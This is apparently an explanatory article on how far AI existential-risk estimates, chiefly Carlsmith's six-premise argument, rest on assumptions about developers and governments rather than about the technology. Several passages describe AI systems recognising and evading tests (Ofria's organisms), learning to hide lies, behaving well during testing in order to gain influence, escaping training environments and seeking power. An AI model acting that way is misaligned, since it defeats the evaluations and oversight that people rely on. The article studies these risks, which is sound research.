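# How far AI risk estimates rest on institutional rather than technical premises

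## What an AI risk estimate is made of

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a stated kind of catastrophe, usually by a stated date. The best-known estimates concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry behind them is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, and about whether people could keep control of such systems once they became very capable. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and individual authors.

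Any estimate of AI risk rests on claims about both machines and people. The claims about machines concern how soon very capable systems will arrive and how hard alignment is, meaning the work of making a system pursue the aims its developers intended. The claims about people concern whether a company will release a system after its own staff have warned against it, and whether a government will step in after the first serious accident. A single percentage doesn't show how these claims were combined. Two forecasters might both answer 10%, one because she thinks alignment is nearly hopeless but trusts governments to act in time, the other because he thinks alignment is fairly easy but expects companies to botch it anyway.

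### Judgements, not frequencies

A 10% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief (philosophers call it a credence), or roughly how a person would bet on it. Insurers can work out how often a certain type of house burns down from counts of past fires, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Weather forecasters earn trust in their percentages because it rains on about three in ten of the days they mark 30%. Nobody can build that kind of record for an event that can happen at most once.

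People who give these numbers often acknowledge their limits. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said in the interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly cautions that its results summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real-world frequencies.

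AI risk estimates can be useful even though they are credences rather than measured frequencies. Assessing one involves identifying the other beliefs that produced it and judging whether those beliefs are sound, whereas assessing a frequency mainly involves checking the quality of the data.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Some authors publish the steps behind their risk estimates. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines a scenario in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It breaks the scenario into six premises, assigns each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. This decomposed estimate is unusually useful for separating beliefs about machines from beliefs about people.

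The systems Carlsmith has in mind have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

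Every value after the first in his list is a conditional probability, the chance that a claim is true given that all the earlier ones are. The notation is P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", and the rule for combining two claims is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose rain tomorrow has a 50% chance, and the organisers of a match would cancel in 40% of the cases where it rains. The chance of rain followed by cancellation is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The 40% carries no information about dry days. Carlsmith applies the same rule five times over:

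| Premise | In plain words | 2021 value | Running product (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
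| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to about 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

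The values in the lower rows are conditional on the premises above them. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will disempower humanity at 5.4%. The 40% for disempowerment applies only to worlds where misaligned systems are already operating and have done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In those worlds people have, among other things, failed to prevent that damage. A forecaster has to imagine living in such a world before answering, and Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly. If they treat the premises as less connected than they are, their values will be wrong.

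Carlsmith argues for some of his probabilities in much more depth than others. His figure for timelines is a personal forecast that the report does not argue for, and he invites readers to replace it. On incentives, he thinks planning and awareness will probably make systems more useful, but he leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work instead. He finds the difficulty of alignment harder to estimate. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways on any input, but the premise concerns only good behaviour in the circumstances a system will actually meet, and he is much less sure how hard that is to achieve. The comparison in the premise also depends on what decision-makers find attractive to deploy, so it is not purely a claim about engineering.

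He gives high-impact failures 65% because, once the earlier premises hold, somebody is likely to give in to temptation. The remaining 35% reflects limits to what the systems can do, the strong interest that companies and governments have in avoiding a loss of that size, and the chance that visible, survivable failures might prompt people to act before a worse one. He is torn on disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the loss of all human power, and he doesn't assume the first would lead to the second, especially if AI capabilities rise slowly. But a world that has let things go that far is in dire shape, and he is far from certain that it would respond effectively. An earlier part of the report discusses how people might correct such failures, through measures ranging from product recalls to globally coordinated bans, and why those measures might fall short. He admits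 he has thought little about the last premise, which is included because someone could hold that a future run by AI systems would be good, in which case losing power to them need not be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith describes his numbers as unstable and asks readers not to rely on them heavily. The product of his premises' probabilities is about 1% when he assigns low values to all of them and about 40% when he assigns high values. His own central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking systems, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

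### The revision of 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. He gave no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell what he had changed his mind about.

Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the product only to 7.9% (own calculations from the 2021 values). Certainty about incentives as well would bring it to 9.9%, still just short of the new figure. So faster progress in AI probably doesn't account for the whole revision, and some of it seems to come from later premises or from routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Raising either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to 78% would take the product to the same 10%, although the first change would mostly reflect bad news about machines and the second, perhaps, bad news about how well people respond to disasters.

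Carlsmith later condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press collection. The latest figure in the report itself is above 10%. Another of his later essays, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what would have to be true for an attempted takeover to be a rational choice from an AI system's own standpoint. It sorts the conditions into the system's capacity for planning, the content of its goals, and the incentives it faces. This more detailed account of the system helps with judging whether the failures in premise 4 would occur, but it doesn't replace the six premises, which also need people to deploy the system and then fail to stop it. In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he now works for one of the companies whose conduct his premises are partly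 about.

### How far the headline numbers spread

Most published estimates don't show how they were reached. The largest recent set is from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the results of the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question pooled together, about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more.

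A year earlier the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. The mean may be the better guide to how much opinion changed, because people tend to guess round numbers, and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from 5% to 10%.

Survey estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on when they are asked. The same paper describes a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, which used a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between this figure and the AI Impacts result largely to self-selection, since people who attend such an event tend to be worried already, and partly to differences in wording and date. Selection can also lower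 estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was instead when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The survey paper can't fully explain the 56-year gap between such similar questions, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk estimate.

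A third set of numbers shows how risk estimates depend on technical progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a May and June 2026 survey of a standing panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still no more than a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The forecasters' stated reason was that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, so the gap reflects assumptions about how people respond as well as about the technology. They disagreed about that response, and some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

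### What counts as a catastrophe

These figures can't simply be ranked from low to high, because they are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In Carlsmith's argument, the catastrophe is humanity's permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. FRI's 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts used a much narrower definition, which covered only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

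In one possible future, AI systems permanently hold all the power, while people live in reasonable comfort with no say in anything that matters. Carlsmith would almost certainly count this as an existential catastrophe, and the AI Impacts question also covers it, but the definition in FRI's collaboration excludes it. Someone sure this future was coming could therefore consistently answer 95% to Carlsmith's question and 0% to FRI's.

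If an AI system released a pathogen that killed a billion people, and the survivors then shut the system down and rebuilt, that would be a catastrophe under FRI's 2026 panel question. It would not be one under Carlsmith's argument, because humanity recovers its position, or under the collaboration's definition. The causes covered also differ, since Carlsmith leaves out cases where people use obedient AI systems for terrible ends, while the AI Impacts question covers anything that future AI advances might bring about.

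Risk estimates are higher when less harm counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study of 272 experts defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. On that definition, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a chance above 10% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute shows the effect within a single panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

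The definition of catastrophe can also affect how much an estimate depends on human conduct. If a catastrophe must be permanent, people have many chances to notice a failure and reverse it, and a forecaster has to judge whether they will. That judgment matters much less if harm done in a single week can meet the definition, because people have fewer chances to respond before it is met.

Once definitions match, the remaining differences between estimates reflect different beliefs about the world. How much does one person's estimate depend on what she expects developers, governments and the public to do? And when two people's estimates are far apart, how much of the gap comes from different forecasts of what people will do, and how much from different beliefs about machines?

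## Telling institutional premises from technical ones

To answer both questions, we need to tell which parts of an estimate are about people. This is hard because an engineering fact rarely causes a disaster by itself. Carlsmith gives the example of aeroplanes. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would probably not fly, so there would not be constant crashes. The engineering would be just as bad if planes did crash constantly, and only the behaviour of airlines and passengers would differ.

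An institutional premise is a claim about what developers, governments or the public will do, holding the properties of AI systems fixed. A technical premise is a claim about what AI systems are like, or how hard they are to build and align, holding human conduct fixed. A mixed premise depends on both human conduct and the technical facts. An evaluative premise is a claim about how bad an outcome would be, not whether it will happen.

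### The test

We can classify a premise by asking whether its probability would change in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the AI systems stay the same, but developers are more careful or more reckless, or regulators are stricter or weaker. In the second, the people stay the same, but the systems are more or less capable, or easier or harder to align. The premise is institutional if its probability changes only in the first case, technical if it changes only in the second, and mixed if it changes in both.

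One of Carlsmith's examples is a clear technical case. A team trains a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and then it will go to the wrong place when somebody moves the arrow. Given the training method, the chance of this doesn't depend on how greedy the company is or how alert the government is. If the team notices the fault a week before launch, whether the company ships the system anyway is an institutional matter, because one company would delay the same system that another would ship.

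Keeping the people fixed means keeping their policy fixed, such as a company's policy of releasing any system that passes a certain set of tests. Their actions can still change, because people act on what they see. A cautious company that would release a good system will hold back a visibly bad one without becoming more cautious. Likewise, keeping a system fixed means keeping what it would do in each situation the same. Its actual behavior can still vary, because people partly choose the situations it meets.

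Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if faulty objectives wouldn't make it misbehave on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if they don't make it misbehave on the inputs it will in fact receive. Full alignment depends only on the system, while practical alignment also depends on its surroundings, which people can do a lot to change. He compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. An employer doesn't need to reform Bob's character if he pays him for the work and keeps him away from the company bank account, but a more careless employer might lose his savings to Bob.

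The test also has to respect the order of the premises. Carlsmith's later probabilities are conditional, so the people and the systems may vary only within worlds where the earlier premises hold. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims. On that version, disempowerment becomes less likely if nobody ever deploys a misaligned system, so its probability depends on every human decision that comes before it. On the conditional version, people have already made those decisions, and only what they do next can vary.

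### Applying it to Carlsmith's argument

The timelines premise comes closest to being purely technical. It concerns what people could build and afford by 2070, so it can be true even if nobody builds anything. The definition of the systems also excludes some human conduct. They must beat the best humans at tasks that bring significant power "in today's world". In a reply to one reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith explains that he wanted this wording to leave room for a future in which everyone has strengthened their defences and the systems don't gain much power after all. Those defences therefore affect the disempowerment premise rather than the timelines premise.

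Most of the doubt about Carlsmith's incentives premise concerns machines, although the premise sounds like a claim about people. He assumes there will be strong incentives to automate powerful kinds of work, and doubts only whether planning systems are the way to do it. He also uses the word "incentives" unusually broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

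The incentives premise still depends partly on human conduct. Carlsmith imagines a chief executive's job split among four systems, which separately propose plans, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and break them into tasks. People could do some of these jobs themselves, which would provide a check on the machines but also slow them down. How much delay a company will accept depends on the company and its rivals. Buyers who fear planning systems might also choose other kinds. The premise is therefore partly institutional and partly technical, though the technical part looks larger.

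The alignment difficulty premise is both technical and institutional because Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building practically aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Whether a system is practically aligned depends on its surroundings, and whether it looks attractive depends on who is judging it. If two countries had the same engineers and AI systems, but only one made companies pay for any damage their systems did, fewer doubtful systems would look attractive in that country. The comparison in the premise would change, although nobody had learned anything new about alignment.

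There is a trace of this in his own numbers. In an appendix Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises and drops the one about incentives. His probability for alignment difficulty then falls from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive. The two figures imply a third (own calculation). He gives strong incentives an 80% chance once the systems are feasible, so if *x* is his probability for alignment difficulty when such incentives are absent,

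0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x*,

and *x* comes to 15%. That is a large drop from 40%, although a rounding error of two points in the 35% would put *x* anywhere from 5% to 25%. It isn't a clean run of the test either. A world without strong incentives is, on his account, mostly a world where planning systems turned out not to be very useful, and that is a fact about machines. The drop shows that the premise depends on what looks attractive to deploy. How much of the attraction comes from human character and how much from the systems' usefulness remains open.

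With different wording, the same worry becomes almost purely technical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps this step of the argument onto the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that are misaligned with human goals. That claim doesn't depend on whether anybody finds the systems attractive. The labels in this section therefore apply to particular sentences rather than topics, so a mixed premise about alignment doesn't make "alignment" as such mixed.

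The premise about high-impact failures is also partly institutional and partly technical. Of Carlsmith's three reasons for doubting it, two concern people's caution, and the third is that the machines may have limited abilities or pursue only short-term aims. Thorstad's shorter wording is that some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways", which is close to the wording in Carlsmith's own abstract. A reader could easily take that for a claim about machines alone, because it omits the word "deployed" from the full premise.

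On disempowerment, Carlsmith says explicitly that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on both the system's capability and the opposition it faces. For example, a system that is excellent at hacking by 2021 standards may still fail, because it has to beat the defences of its own time. The probability of disempowerment therefore rises with the system's hacking skill and falls as defences improve.

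The catastrophe premise is largely a value judgment. Two people could agree on every fact about a future run by AI systems and still disagree about whether humanity had lost most of what mattered. Carlsmith regards the premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. It also has a factual side, since someone who believes that all highly intelligent minds would arrive at the same good values might expect AI rulers to govern well. Carlsmith is unconvinced, and points out that a chess program that aims to lose won't conclude, as it gets smarter, that it ought to win.

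The disempowerment premise also involves evaluative questions. The reviewer in Open Philanthropy's document asked whether humanity has lost power in the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human minds take over the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and, if they don't, on how far the change was intended. Information about computers or governments would not settle whether the emulations count as human.

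| Premise | Effect of changing the people | Effect of changing the systems | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Some, through spending | Large | Mostly technical |
| Incentives | Some, through what buyers and companies will accept | Large | Mixed, leaning technical |
| Alignment difficulty | Yes, through the inputs and what looks attractive | Yes | Mixed |
| High-impact failures | Yes, through release decisions and precautions | Yes | Mixed |
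| Disempowerment | Yes, through defence and correction | Yes | Mixed |
| Catastrophe | Little | Some, through what the systems do with power | Largely evaluative |

### Four hard cases

Suppose researchers find a safety method that works, but using it delays each new system by six months. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes call this kind of burden an "alignment tax". The length of the delay is a technical fact, but whether companies accept it is an institutional one that depends partly on how close their rivals are. A company with a two-year lead can accept a six-month delay, while one with a two-month lead may feel that it can't. A forecaster who says "alignment won't be solved in time" may mean that no method will exist, or that one will exist and companies won't accept the delay. These are very different forecasts, so she ought to say which she means.

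Investment raises a similar problem for timelines. Carlsmith cites, among other evidence, a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as its reference point, extrapolates from how machine learning improves with scale, and gives more than a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Larger training runs cost money, so the extrapolation also depends on continued investment. If doubled spending brought the systems five years sooner, the technical facts would be the same. The timelines premise therefore combines a technical question, what a given sum will buy, with an institutional one, how much people will decide to spend.

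The third case is an early warning that fails to prevent a later disaster. Carlsmith calls early, survivable failures of this kind warning shots. Wasting one is often an institutional failure, but the cause can also be technical. Suppose a company catches its system lying in a test and trains it with penalties for lying. As Carlsmith points out, the system may learn only to avoid the lies that testers can detect. If disaster follows, an outsider might well conclude that the company ignored the warning, when in fact it acted and the remedy didn't work. If a more conscientious company would also have failed with the methods then available, the failure was technical.

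The hardest case is a system that hides its faults. Carlsmith quotes Luke Muehlhauser's account of a simple precedent from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who studied simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the new organism copied itself in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some escaped deletion.

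Ofria found the first trick because he was diligent. A careless experimenter would have stopped after the first test and believed that everything was fine, so that part of the story is institutional. The second trick got past a diligent experimenter, at least for a while, so that part is mostly technical. The same division applies to AI developers. If a careless developer would miss a system's faults but a diligent one would find them, the chance of missing them depends largely on which kind of developer builds the system. If both would miss them, diligence doesn't change what the tests find. A diligent developer might still refuse to release a system she had no way to check, but that is a separate claim about a separate decision.

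### Whether the distinction is empty

A sceptic could fairly object that these cases would make every premise both technical and institutional. The abilities and faults of AI systems come from budgets, deadlines and choices about training, so a claim about the systems is always partly a claim about the people who made them. People's caution, in turn, depends on what the systems have done so far. If the systems and the people can't really vary independently, the two labels don't separate one kind of premise from another.

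The reviewer in Open Philanthropy's document strengthens this complaint somewhat by suggesting that a large collection of separate AI models might one day do the work of a whole company. Serious misalignment might then come from decisions about how the models interact, and have little to do with how each was trained. Understanding such a collection could be more like understanding a large institution than a neural network. If so, part of the technical problem of alignment would be a problem of organisation. Carlsmith called the point important and useful, but thought that much of the relevant thinking would probably still happen inside the individual models.

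The complaint is partly correct, because probably no premise in an argument like this one is purely technical or purely institutional. But the test can still rank premises, because it measures how far a probability moves. Similarly, we can't divide the area of a rectangular field into square metres due to its length and square metres due to its width, but we can work out how much the area would grow if the farmer moved one fence by ten metres.

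To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster puts the probability of disempowerment at 40%. She would say 15% if governments reacted as well as she can seriously imagine, and 70% if they reacted as badly as she can seriously imagine. With ordinary governments, she would say 25% for the weakest systems she thinks likely and 60% for the strongest. Her estimate changes by 55 points with government reactions and by 35 with the strength of the systems, so for her the premise is mixed and leans institutional. For timelines, spending changes her estimate by 10 points and technical progress changes it by 60. If the distinction between institutional and technical premises were empty, the two premises should have given similar results.

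The weak point in this reply is the choice of range. Someone who can't imagine a competent government will find that people matter little, because she never varies their behaviour much. So two forecasters may rank the same premise differently without either having made a mistake. Carlsmith takes a similar view of another distinction he relies on, between misbehaviour that comes from a system's objectives and misbehaviour from other faults. He doubts that this distinction will always be deep or easy to draw, but adds that this doesn't make it useless.

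### A narrow and a broad sorting

The published numbers give one probability for each premise, without dividing it into a human part and a machine part, so any calculation from them has to count a mixed premise as wholly human or wholly machine. A careful analysis therefore reports its results under more than one sorting of the premises. Two sortings are enough for Carlsmith's argument. In both, a "response premise" is one placed on the human side.

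The narrow sorting counts only the two response premises, high-impact failures and disempowerment, as institutional. These premises assume that the systems exist and are already dangerous, and much of the remaining doubt is about what people do. The broad sorting adds incentives and alignment difficulty, because these also depend on what people want to build and are willing to deploy. Both sortings treat timelines as technical, since that premise is about what is feasible and spending seems to be the smaller part of it. Both treat catastrophe as an evaluative premise, neither institutional nor technical.

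Neither sorting gives a strict limit on how much human conduct matters. The narrow sorting leaves out the human side of alignment difficulty, but it also counts a system's hacking skill as a human response, because that skill affects disempowerment. The broad sorting probably overstates the human part. If someone raises her figure for alignment difficulty because neural networks have proved harder to understand than she expected, the broad sorting counts this as a change of mind about people. Neither sorting puts timelines on the human side, though anyone who thinks governments may well halt the largest training runs has reason to put them there.

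## Whether developers will deploy misaligned systems despite warnings

Both classifications put high-impact failures on the human side, because a misaligned system can usually do little damage until somebody gives it work in the real world. Carlsmith devotes a chapter of his report to why anyone would deploy such a system. He counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory and gains real influence, even if only through people following its instructions.

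Carlsmith begins with reasons to expect caution. If engineers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects a shortage of profitable house-cleaning robots rather than many robots that kill cats. Failures also cost companies money. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And anyone who builds a doomsday virus has a strong personal interest in keeping it contained. So Carlsmith worries less about systems that behave too badly to be useful than about systems that do valuable work, look well behaved, and would seek power in some situation that nobody tested.

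### How a sensible developer could release one

Carlsmith divides the decision into two parts: how likely the developer thinks it is that the system is misaligned, and what the developer expects to gain or lose in each case. A small formula shows how the parts interact (the formula and its figures are an illustration made here, not his). Suppose a developer gains *G* if the system is aligned, loses *L* if it is misaligned, and puts the chance of misalignment at *p*. On average, release pays when

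(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing an aligned system and lose $40 billion, roughly what Boeing lost, by releasing a misaligned one, release pays whenever the probability of misalignment, *p*, is below 20%. If a misaligned system would also do $960 billion of damage to other people, release is worthwhile for everybody taken together only if *p* is below about 1%. At 5%, a developer that considers only its own accounts will release the system although everybody else would prefer that it didn't, and it can do so without misjudging anything or wishing anyone harm.

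Carlsmith compares releasing a dangerous AI system to emitting carbon, which creates what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders. He notes that, unlike emitters, who suffer little and late from their own emissions, the makers of a dangerous AI system might die from it quite soon. But a single release may add very little to the total danger. If each of fifty releases carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

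Outsiders can also gain from a release. A cure for a disease is worth more to patients than to the company that sells it. If the total gain in the example were $100 billion, society's threshold would rise to about 9%, much closer to the developer's 20%. The argument therefore holds only if the harms to outsiders are much larger than the benefits to them. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failures would often meet that condition, and the loss of all human power certainly would.

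Besides profit, Carlsmith lists power for a company or country, prestige, the chance to solve social problems and the thrill of discovery as reasons to deploy an AI system. A misaligned system can still bring some of these rewards, because it may earn money for years before it meets a situation in which it misbehaves. Carlsmith doesn't think personal danger would necessarily deter developers, since people have knowingly risked their lives for glory, military victory and scientific discovery.

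Companies lose more by waiting when they face competition, so a company with a narrow lead may refuse a safety delay that one with a secure lead would accept. Its refusal then puts the same pressure on its rivals. Competition can also shrink *L*, because a developer may count only the harm that its own release adds. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, that added harm can look close to zero, and the rival can reason the same way.

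Carlsmith doesn't claim that such a race must happen. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market but haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent it. Whether AI will resemble the drug industry in this respect is an empirical question about institutions.

The risk also depends on how many developers can build these systems. Once one can, others will follow unless somebody works to prevent it, and they will differ in caution, confidence and the laws that apply to them. Suppose each developer has a one in ten chance of being careless enough to release a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty (own calculations). These figures assume that the developers' failings are independent, which is too strong an assumption because some developments, such as a cheap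 and reliable alignment method, would help all of them at once.

One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team, objects that the climate comparison is misleading because far fewer people will be able to build advanced AI than can burn fuel. This is a good objection for the early years, when the number of developers able to build it may be nearer three than twenty, but it weakens as the technology spreads. Carlsmith adds that careless developers may pull ahead because they spend less on alignment, although he notes that responsible developers tend to have more talent and money.

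The systems' usefulness may be the hardest thing to resist. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and pay them in food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and plan election campaigns, and will do so for the right reward, but they would take power if that got them more food. When the next pandemic starts, somebody will want the vaccine. Politicians who refuse the chimps' help will lose to those who accept it. As more people use the chimps for more things, the chimps will come across opportunities that the laboratory never offered.

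Tests may not reveal misalignment before deployment. Even a system with no inclination to deceive may pass every test and still behave badly in situations its developers didn't think of. A system with long-term aims of its own has a further reason to behave well during testing, because deployment will give it more influence. Carlsmith expects early versions of such deception to be crude, like the lies of small children. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since developers who can catch crude deception may still be fooled by systems much cleverer than they are.

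Finally, a system may gain influence that nobody chose to give it. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system breaks out of its training or testing environment.

### Releasing in ignorance and releasing after a warning

Much of this argument holds even if no developer ignores a warning. A developer may honestly believe that *p* is 2% because the system passed every test. As with Ofria's organisms, whether that ignorance is a human failing depends on whether a more diligent developer would have found the fault.

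A warning raises *p*, but it may not raise it far enough to change the decision. In the example above, staff might persuade management that the risk is 15% rather than 2%. Management could accept that estimate and still release the system, because its threshold is 20%. It would have accepted both the warning and the risk, though outsiders would say it had ignored the warning. More information about the system wouldn't have helped much here, but it would have helped to make the developer bear a larger share of the potential losses, for instance through legal liability.

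How specific the warning is also matters. Developers have heard for years that advanced AI systems in general might be misaligned, but this is little evidence about any one product. Predicting that a developer will watch a particular system misbehave and then release it is a much stronger claim about human conduct. Carlsmith mainly expects the milder case, where the system seems fine. But he also finds it plausible that nearly all reasonably cautious developers will one day know that the most capable systems are prone to seek power in realistic situations, and that people will use those systems anyway.

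In practice, developers often know of some faults and have to guess at others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats the two separately. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. The first argument amounts to a case for using systems with known faults because those faults are unlikely to do much damage. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it has the same form as the formula above, so it is only as good as the estimate of harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

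In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned, disputes the reasoning behind this conclusion. It argues that success at alignment and success at testing for it are not independent, because if training had gone wrong without anyone noticing, that would be a reason to doubt the tests.

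Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the assessment. If a misaligned model would pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 0.6%. If it would pass half the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 5%. A developer who assumes a 5% pass rate when the true rate is 50% will release systems that are nine or ten times as likely to be misaligned as it believes, without having received any warning.

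### What the critics say

A natural objection is that a misaligned system usually harms its user first. A firm with a dishonest accountant loses its own money, which is why firms pay for audits and check references. If misaligned systems mostly cheat their users or do poor work, users will demand better ones and developers will have to supply them. On this view, the externality is much smaller than the comparison with carbon emissions suggests.

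The usual reply is that the worst harms would still fall on everybody. A user suffers the harm from a bungled tax return, but only a tiny part of the harm from human disempowerment. Protecting the user is also easier than making the system honest. A company that penalises fraud may teach its system only to avoid getting caught, as with the penalties for lying. The losses that the company can see then stop, so it no longer has a reason to look further. Overuse of antibiotics is similar, because the patient gets better while other people are harmed by resistant bacteria.

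This reply depends heavily on how well AI systems can hide their misconduct, so a dispute that seems to be about corporate incentives is partly technical. If a good part of the misconduct is still discovered, as much human fraud is, users will keep suffering and complaining, and the objection stands.

Neel Nanda, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks the discussion of deployment focuses too much on rational weighing of costs and benefits, and too little on bias. Carlsmith describes his account as a toy model, and he allows for mistaken beliefs, since a developer's confidence depends partly on its standards of evidence. In the formula, bias would mostly make *p* too low. But this understates Nanda's point, because people who have spent years on a project, and whose fortunes depend on it, will probably err in the same direction.

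Errors matter even if developers are unbiased on average. If ten developers judge the same risk and their estimates scatter around the truth, the one most willing to release is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate. Carlsmith mentions the parallel with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the goods.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, objects that the premises cover only systems that look attractive to deploy, although somebody might deploy an unattractive one. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen by accident, which is one reason the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. Lifland also thinks the six premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer will deploy such a system. Carlsmith agrees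 that this state is necessary and that his report could have stressed it more.

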